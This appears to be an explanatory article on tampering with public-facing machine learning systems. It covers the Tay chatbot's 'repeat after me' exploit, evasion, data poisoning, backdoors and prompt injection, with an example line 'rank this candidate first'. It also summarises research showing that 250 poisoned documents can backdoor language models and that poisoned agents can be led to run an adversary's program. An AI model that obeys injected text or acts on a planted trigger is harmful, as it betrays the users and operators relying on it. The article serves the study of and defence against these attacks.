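# Adversarial tampering with public-facing machine learning systems, and why accurate and fair models can still be manipulated

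## What is tampering with a machine learning system, and where does the public come in?

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in example data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. Many such systems take in material from the public, such as posts checked by a content filter, clicks used to make recommendations, photographs sent to a face recognition service, and web pages summarised by a search assistant. Tampering means choosing some of that material to make the system behave as the tamperer wants. The study of such tampering is called adversarial machine learning. Developers commonly judge a system by how often it is right and whether it errs equally often for different groups of people, but a system that does well on both measures can still be easy to manipulate.

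### The Tay chatbot

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging services. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on material from professional comedians, and they planned for it to learn more from the people it talked to. Microsoft's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

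A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from threads on the anonymous message board 4chan. From about eleven in the morning, board users baited the bot more or less at random, with little result beyond their own amusement. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions on 4chan. By the evening, Tay had praised Hitler and agreed that 9/11 was probably an inside job, and Microsoft took it offline.

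Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blames a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and a vulnerability it does not identify. The apology says that before release Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot to make talking to it a positive experience. Its staff had also prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

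Sources disagree about whether Tay learned from its conversations with users. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give Tay as the first real-world example of a poisoning attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because, they say, those conversations updated the bot in real time. A case study from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also describes the attack as poisoning. According to the copy at PromptRiskDB, the "repeat after me" command skewed Tay's dataset towards racist language. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first wrote much the same but retracted it within hours, having found no sign that Tay later reused the planted text. *TayAndYou*, a post on Smerity.com, argues that many of the worst tweets were near copies of older tweets in the training data, and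 that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

Microsoft, however, suggested that Tay was learning, telling reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. A news report in the AI Incident Database records one such tweet praising Caitlyn Jenner and another insulting her. But remarks like these could have come from old training data as easily as from that day's users.

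The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the command produced the worst tweets, Microsoft needed to delete it. If Tay learned from what people told it, they had poisoned it, and the fault lay in letting it learn from strangers without checks. If the insults were in the data from the start, nobody had to tamper with anything. The evidence for the command is the strongest because it rests on dated posts. The evidence for learning is thin, even though Tay has become the standard example of it. The same blogger quotes a developer with a clearer, less famous case. The developer's chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after launch, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user.

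### How outsiders reach a system

A news site might use a machine learning model to block abusive comments. In training, the developers collect old comments, people label each one abusive or acceptable, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In testing, the developers run the model on labelled comments held back from training and count the mistakes. In deployment, the model classifies new, unlabelled comments.

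Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and search assistants, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Then they adjust it with smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. Once deployed, it receives the developer's standing instructions along with whatever the user types.

Anyone who can post a comment, upload a photograph or file a claim controls an input to a live system. Ratings and reports affect the system more slowly. When the news site retrains its filter on comments that readers have reported, each report has a small influence on what the filter will block. Language model developers also collect ratings and sample answers from large numbers of people. The stages therefore overlap, and the public can influence a system's training for as long as it keeps learning from its users.

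People who have never used a system can tamper with the data scraped from the web to train it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that making the best use of computing power when training a model with 520 billion parameters would require 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, far more than any staff could read. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a person who buys a lapsed domain on the list can replace the content that others later download from it.

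Many assistants also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question, for the model to use in its answer. Anyone who can edit one of those pages can affect the answer without changing the model. Finally, developers download finished models and datasets made by others. MITRE describes a case in which people who downloaded a poisoned model risked receiving and spreading misinformation.

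### Four kinds of attack

Researchers call the person or group behind an attack the adversary, who could be anyone from a bored teenager to a foreign intelligence service. The attacks fall into four categories.

- Evasion is changing an input to a finished model so that its output is wrong. Someone swaps a letter in a slur for a digit, and the comment filter lets it through. The altered input is an adversarial example.
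- Data poisoning is adding, removing or altering training data to change what a model learns. A group reports a rival's harmless comments as abuse, month after month, until the retrained filter blocks them.
- A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. A classifier sorts photographs correctly, except that it puts any picture with a small printed patch into the category the adversary picked.
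- Prompt injection is text that a language model should treat as material to read but follows as an instruction. A job application contains the line "rank this candidate first", and the screening assistant does.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by type of system, either predictive AI (filters, classifiers, risk scores) or generative AI, and then by the stage at which the attack happens. Evasion happens during deployment and poisoning during training. Backdoor poisoning requires both stages, because the adversary plants the behaviour during training and later supplies the trigger. However, someone who controls the model or its source code can plant a backdoor without touching the data.

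Prompt injection, broadly defined, includes direct injection, in which users type their own instructions to override the developer's. In indirect injection, the instructions are in a web page or document that the model processes for a user, who is the victim. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command.

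The March 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues is still the one that NIST lists on its website.

### What the adversary wants, knows and can change

No system is secure against every attack, so any claim of security needs a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can change.

The goals in the NIST taxonomy come from ordinary computer security. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the adversary wants. An availability breakdown makes the system useless or unreachable for other people. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where a user gets round the developer's restrictions on outputs. They also list privacy compromise, which covers the theft of training data or of the model itself. Theft matters here mainly because an adversary can practise attacks on a stolen model.

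An adversary's knowledge of a system ranges from white-box, where they have the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box knowledge falls in between. A member of the public usually starts with black-box knowledge, but researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a system performs in the worst case. The public can come closer to this worst case than it seems, because anyone can inspect a model whose developers have published its parameters, and attacks that work on one model often work on others.

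Capabilities are what the adversary can alter. For predictive systems, the taxonomy distinguishes control of the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs at deployment. It separates adversaries who can set the labels on training data from those who cannot, and it also counts query access as a capability. For generative systems, it adds control of outside resources such as web pages. The public can normally control inputs, send queries, publish web pages and supply some of the training data, but it rarely controls the source code.

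A threat model for the comment filter might assume that the adversary wants to get one abusive comment published, can see only whether earlier attempts got through, and can change the spelling but not the meaning, using at most ten accounts. A filter that withstands this adversary may still fail against one with ten thousand accounts, and testing with ten accounts would not reveal that weakness.

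### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the field back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. It became a practical problem with email. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to fool linear spam filters in 2004, and Lowd and Meek did so at about the same time. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks a message whose total is too high, so a spammer can lower the total by adding harmless words.

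*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a 2006 paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, separated attacks that alter what a system learns from attacks that exploit a system already trained. NIST divides attacks by stage in much the same way. In the first known poisoning attack, also from 2006, Perdisci and colleagues generated fake network traffic to mislead a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues wrote training messages that counted as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter that learned from them began to block legitimate mail.

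Attacks on neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image and language systems, took off in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found how to compute small changes to an input that would change a model's answer. Szegedy's group coined the term adversarial example for such an input, and the mathematics behind these examples explains why high accuracy gives so little protection. Later attacks worked on physical objects. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues misled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, which used the kind of small image patch described above. By July 2024, NIST had counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published since 2021.

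### What accuracy and fairness tests measure

Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs on ordinary test data that no adversary has touched. It can hide a great deal, for instance a model that makes most of its mistakes about one group of people, and so many developers also measure a fairness gap. This is the largest difference in error rate between two groups among people with the same true label:

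fairness gap = max over y of | P(error | group 0, label y) − P(error | group 1, label y) |

Here P(error | group 0, label y) is the share of mistakes among the people in group 0 whose true label is y. The formula compares error rates between the groups separately for honest claimants and for cheats. A gap of zero satisfies the criterion called equalised odds.

Suppose a benefits office has a model that flags fraudulent claims, and tests it on 1,500 claims that investigators have already settled. The numbers are invented.

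| True label | Group | Claims | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Honest | 1 | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Fraudulent | 0 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Fraudulent | 1 | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The model makes 107 mistakes, so its clean accuracy is 1,393 out of 1,500, or 92.9%. The error rates differ by 3 percentage points among honest claimants and by 5 among fraudulent ones. The fairness gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.05.

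Both figures are averages over the test claims. The office can use them to predict next year's results only if next year's claims resemble the test claims and nobody selects claims to cause errors. Claims can change without any tampering, for example when a recession brings in a new sort of claimant. Selection is a harder problem because people look for claims that this particular model gets wrong and then submit more of them. An adversary may submit only a kind of claim that never appeared in the test data and so had no effect on either figure.

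Suppose typing a certain phrase into the free-text box makes the model pass any claim. None of the 1,500 test claims contains the phrase, so the accuracy of 92.9% and the fairness gap of 0.05 are correct for those claims. Then the phrase spreads on a forum and every fraudulent claimant uses it. On the same mix of claims, the model now misses all 300 frauds, makes 372 mistakes in total and is right 75.2% of the time. The fairness gap shrinks because frauds from both groups now always get through, leaving only the 3-point difference among honest claimants. An office that watched only this gap would record an improvement. If only the fraudulent claimants in group 1 had used the phrase, the gap would have risen to 0.90.

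Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the output stays correct under every change the threat model allows. If fraudulent claimants can add text and nobody else alters anything, this model's robust accuracy was already 75.2% on the day of the test, before anyone had discovered the phrase. The office could have found this only by searching for such phrases itself, because its old claims contained none.

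## Why can an accurate model be fooled by a chosen input?

The benefits office's model scored 92.9% on settled claims, yet one phrase would have got any fraudulent claim past it. An adversary needs only one such mistake that they can trigger, even if it rarely occurs by chance.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let f be the model, x an input and y its true label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error rates:

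average error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

worst-case error = P( f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x) )

P is the probability when x and y are drawn at random from the distribution of ordinary inputs. B(x) is the set of inputs that the threat model allows the adversary to turn x into, including x itself. Clean accuracy estimates one minus the average error, and robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case error.

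The same difference appears in training. Developers usually adjust a model's parameters θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, resisting an adversary requires a different target, in which the adversary picks the most damaging change δ from an allowed set Δ before anyone takes the average:

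ordinary target = E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

robust target = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on inputs they have attacked themselves, aims at the robust target.

The worst-case error cannot be lower than the average error, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged. But a low average error does not limit how high the worst-case error can be. In an extreme version of the benefits example, the model misjudges every claim that contains the phrase and judges every other claim correctly. The average error is 0 if nobody types the phrase by chance, but the worst-case error is 1 if the adversary can add the phrase to any claim.

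### A thousand weak signals

A developer who found the phrase could block it, but other models have no single flaw to fix, because what makes them accurate also makes them vulnerable. The following example is adapted from Tsipras and colleagues.

Suppose a classifier has to choose between the labels +1 and −1 using 1,000 measured properties of the input, called features. Each feature varies independently around a mean of +0.1 when the label is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from the sign of one feature is right only 54% of the time, so the classifier adds up all 1,000 features and uses the sign of the total. For an input labelled +1, the average total is 100. The random variation partly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of only √1,000, or about 31.6. Zero is therefore 3.16 standard deviations below the average total, and the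 classifier is right 99.92% of the time.

Suppose an adversary moves every feature by 0.2 against the label. Each move is a fifth of the feature's standard deviation, too small to stand out on its own. But 1,000 such moves shift the total by 200, from an average of 100 to an average of −100, so the classifier is right 0.08% of the time. The altered input has the same statistics as an ordinary input of the opposite class.

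In general, with d features of mean η and an adversary who can move each by ε,

accuracy = Φ( √d × (η − ε) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Without an adversary, more features mean higher accuracy, because many weak signals add up. Once ε exceeds η, more features mean lower accuracy, because the adversary's small changes add up in the same way. Random changes do not. If a coin toss decided whether each feature moved up or down by 0.2, accuracy would slip only from 99.92% to 99.90%.

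The setting that Tsipras and colleagues study also includes one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time and which small changes cannot flip. A developer who ignored the weak features and used only this one would get a model that is right 95% of the time, with or without an adversary. To reach 99%, a model has to predict against the strong feature in at least four-fifths of the cases where that feature is wrong, and it can identify those cases only from the weak features. An adversary can therefore change the weak features so that they contradict a strong feature that is right. The model cannot distinguish this input from one where the strong feature is wrong, so it predicts against the strong feature just as often, and those predictions are now errors. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting a model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however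 much data it was trained on.

### Would a larger test set settle it?

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 random trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This bound holds for inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test inputs.

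An adversary searches deliberately instead of drawing at random, and so can reach inputs that random testing would practically never produce. In the 1,000-feature example, 10,000 random trials would turn up about eight mistakes, but a random input's total would fall as far on the wrong side as the average attacked input's only about once in eight billion draws. Even random inputs could work against a failure rate of 0.03%, since a script would hit a failure about once in 3,300 tries and could then send the same input again.

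Training a model on inputs with random noise added does little to protect it from attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that read handwritten digits, causing it to misread 89.4% of them. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked digits cut it to 17.9% against the same attack method. Random noise is a poor substitute because, on average, it doesn't push the model's output in any particular direction.

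### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers agree that small, chosen changes fool accurate models but still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to near-linearity. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an adversary moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so even a small ε can raise the total a lot. Neural networks are not linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a quick attack that treats the network as linear and changes the input in a single step. The digit reader failed under this attack, and its average confidence in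 its wrong answers was 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. If it held, an image and its attacked version should lie within one region where the network is exactly linear. They did not, and the network's response bent more along the direction of the attack than along a random one. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation. However, small changes may still add up, because a response can bend many times and keep rising.

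Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that accurate models can be fooled because of the data they learn from. In their account, images contain patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. A model trained only for accuracy uses these patterns because nothing in its training distinguishes them from features people recognize, such as ears or tails.

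In one experiment, researchers used the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary model put it in another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as ships. Yet a new model trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harsher version, the researchers gave all the images from a given class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still scored 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore carry real information about the classes.

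This account also explains why an attack designed for one model can work on another. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an adversary who cannot see inside a company's model can build their own model and test attacks on it.

Fragile patterns probably don't explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial examples that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting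 points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. A sizeable share of successful attacks left the copies largely unaffected when the changes to the input were very small, but with larger changes, most attacks worked through patterns that all the copies had learned.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had filtered fragile patterns out of a training set and obtained a fairly robust model by ordinary training. With a stricter limit on what the model had to withstand, ordinary training on the filtered images gave 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for adversarial training, because the filter had left some fragile patterns in the images.

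Schmidt and colleagues suspect that accurate models can be fooled because they are trained on too little data. They study a simple case with two overlapping clouds of points, where one example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% average error. The number of examples needed to learn one that also withstands an adversary grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the algorithm. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, since adversarial training produced a network that resisted attacks on its training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

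If a lack of data were the only problem, enough data would remove the weakness, but in the setting Tsipras and colleagues describe, no amount would. The evidence so far lies between the two. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a larger network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy on attacked images. More data evidently helps, but the network still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images.

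A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A small push on many overlapping features can then add up to a large change in one of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied the overlap in small networks and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is enough to cause the vulnerability but may not be necessary. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is also cautious about calling superposition the source of the vulnerability.

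These explanations are compatible, and some rely on the same idea that many small effects add up. The relabelling experiment is the strongest piece of evidence, because it is hard to see how a network could learn to recognise real photographs from another network's meaningless quirks. It implies that part of the weakness comes from training for accuracy, so better accuracy alone is unlikely to remove it.

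### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversary usually cannot edit the pixels a camera records, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* whether altering the object itself could fool a classifier. They built a classifier for 17 common American road signs that was 91% accurate on test images, then computed a pattern of black and white stickers to make it classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Because a camera captures a sign from many positions, they optimised the pattern over photographs taken at various distances and angles.

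They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. Then they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone camera on the car, and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames checked, while a clean stop sign was classified correctly in every frame checked.

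The test conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had full access to the model and cropped each image around the sign by hand. With a looser, partly random crop, the share of images classified as "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70% on average, although 90% were still misclassified. The classifier also did not have to find the sign in a street scene or control a car.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues had already argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such attacks would fail against a detector, which finds signs in a scene, because the attacks worked only from a narrow range of distances. Eykholt's group replied that an improved version of its attack did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition on real drives.

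The broadest test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and tried them on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on publicly available substitute models. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers' own transfer tests. The other two combinations hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. One of them used Eykholt's method, which had transferred less than 20% of the time in the original paper. Three runs per combination, at 5 mph in a car park, are too few for precise rates but enough to show that results from one car are a poor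 guide to results from another.

Part of the reason may be the cars' memory. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had covered it, and dropped it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while a false sign that registers 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

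Later work also finds that fooling one component does not always fool the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a component miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded driving scenes to test attacks on newer planners, which go straight from camera images to a driving path. Changing the pixels directly caused collisions in 38.4% of cases, and a patch designed for physical use caused them in 13.6%. Physical attacks are thus less reliable than the stop-sign result suggests, but they are still dangerous.

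### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the usual threat model lets the adversary change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the limit is 4. People can generally still recognise the altered pictures.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares models from a leaderboard, the newest of which date from 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The best CIFAR-10 model in the analysis has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust figure is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might find mistakes that AutoAttack missed.

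| Benchmark | Allowed change | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best ordinary models reach clean accuracies of 99.5%, 96.1% and 91.0% on the three benchmarks. The loss of accuracy in the last column is the kind of trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues predicted. It does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial cases where a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

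Making a model larger does not by itself protect it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, with changes of at most 3 out of 255, and all three scored below 1.6% out of 100%. When a filter coarsened the image's colours before the model processed it, with the best settings for each size, the largest version scored 88.85% under one of the attacks and the smallest scored 75.94%. Larger models therefore seem to gain more from a defence.

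Bartoldson and colleagues found much the same with adversarial training, where larger networks and more images both raised robust accuracy. But their fitted curves level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips, unless methods improve. People scored about 90% in their small study because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score on this benchmark would require matching some wrong labels.

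Making a model robust to small input changes does not make it categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws this conclusion from four adversarially trained ImageNet models.

Small pixel changes are only one threat model, and often not the relevant one. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that most of the likely attackers either could not make such changes or had no reason to limit themselves to them. Someone who can upload any photograph to an online service can send a different picture instead of adjusting 150,000 colour values by 4 each. Even 100% robust accuracy on these benchmarks would not cover that case.

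## How can training data be tampered with while test scores stay the same?

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can create a weakness and choose what triggers it, while someone trying to fool a finished model has to find a weakness that already exists. If the model otherwise behaves normally, its test scores look like those of an untampered model.

### Why a test misses a backdoor

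Let g be a model trained on clean data, and let f be a copy with a backdoor that gives the same output as g on every input without the trigger. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, so

| accuracy of f − accuracy of g | ≤ P( trigger in x )

where x is an ordinary input drawn at random. If the trigger turns up in one ordinary input in a billion, the backdoor changes clean accuracy by at most one part in a billion, however badly the model behaves when the trigger is there. The fairness gap is almost as insensitive, because each error rate in it shifts by at most the frequency of the trigger among the people it covers. (An adversary can also poison data in order to widen the gap.)

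A tester might still meet the trigger by luck. If it occurs with probability p, the chance that a test of n random items contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is close to n × p when that product is small. For a one-in-a-billion trigger and a test of 10,000 items, the chance is about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The tester would need about 693 million items for an even chance of seeing it. Even then, one sighting adds only one mistake. The benefits office's model made 107 mistakes on 1,500 claims, and nobody would have looked twice at a 108th.

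Training on poisoned examples can also shift a model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, so in practice f and g are never quite identical. A rare trigger limits this side effect and is easier for the model to learn. If a string never occurs in clean text, no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

### 250 documents

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the adversary controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the adversary must supply more poisoned text as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so large models looked hard to poison.

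Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each combination.

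Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to train a model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team ran each model on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

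The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

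The pattern held for a different backdoor, in which the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Their share of the data, which the team varied from 0.1% to 5%, mattered little. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. There, the number of poisoned examples still determined the attack's success when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000, and standard benchmark scores barely changed.

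These results have limits. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but its users will notice. The largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading commercial models. When the team kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the fine-tuning given to commercial assistants, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poison.

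### What survives the rest of training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data in three rounds to make it an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the adversary's address when it encountered the trigger.

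The backdoor still worked. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string in material the agent had to read, the figures were 10.5% for the largest agent, 4.0% for the middle-sized one and 2.1% for the smallest.

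The poisoning did not show up in test scores. Before fine-tuning, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The finished agents never gave the harmful command on an ordinary test set of computer tasks, and gave it in at most 0.06% of responses to other prompts without the trigger.

The bound on clean accuracy depends on how often the trigger occurs in the test data, but the trigger can be far more common elsewhere. A file path that contains a particular company's name may appear in no benchmark and yet appear every day on that company's machines, so the adversary does not have to supply the trigger.

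The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works, which is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly but makes the number large. A success rate of about 8% per attempt, if it were the same for every prompt, would be enough to produce it. The figure also came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. Producing a harmful command that survives fine-tuning therefore took far more poisoned documents than producing gibberish did, so the figure of 250 does not apply to it.

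Poison without a trigger seems to fade more during clean fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the praised company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect through fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

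Larger models retained the planted behaviour better in one study and lost more of it in the other. The studies differ in model sizes, fine-tuning and planted behaviour, so they do not establish how size affects retention. One plausible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about aircraft makers, but the fine-tuning examples never contain a backdoor's trigger.

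### False medical facts without a trigger

Poisoned training data can go undetected if it affects only a rare topic, just as it can if it affects only inputs containing a rare trigger. If a model gives bad answers only about vaccines, and few test questions concern vaccines, its test score hardly changes.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They generated false medical articles with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, replaced some of the training text with them, and trained small language models on the result. According to the paper's supplement, 50,000 such articles cost less than $100, and the models had 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. The team then reviewed hundreds of passages on medical subjects generated by the poisoned and clean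 models.

Replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens made it more likely to spread medical errors, according to researchers quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost $5 to make, and found 4.8% more harmful content. The effect was modest, but it required no trigger, so an ordinary patient's question could bring it out.

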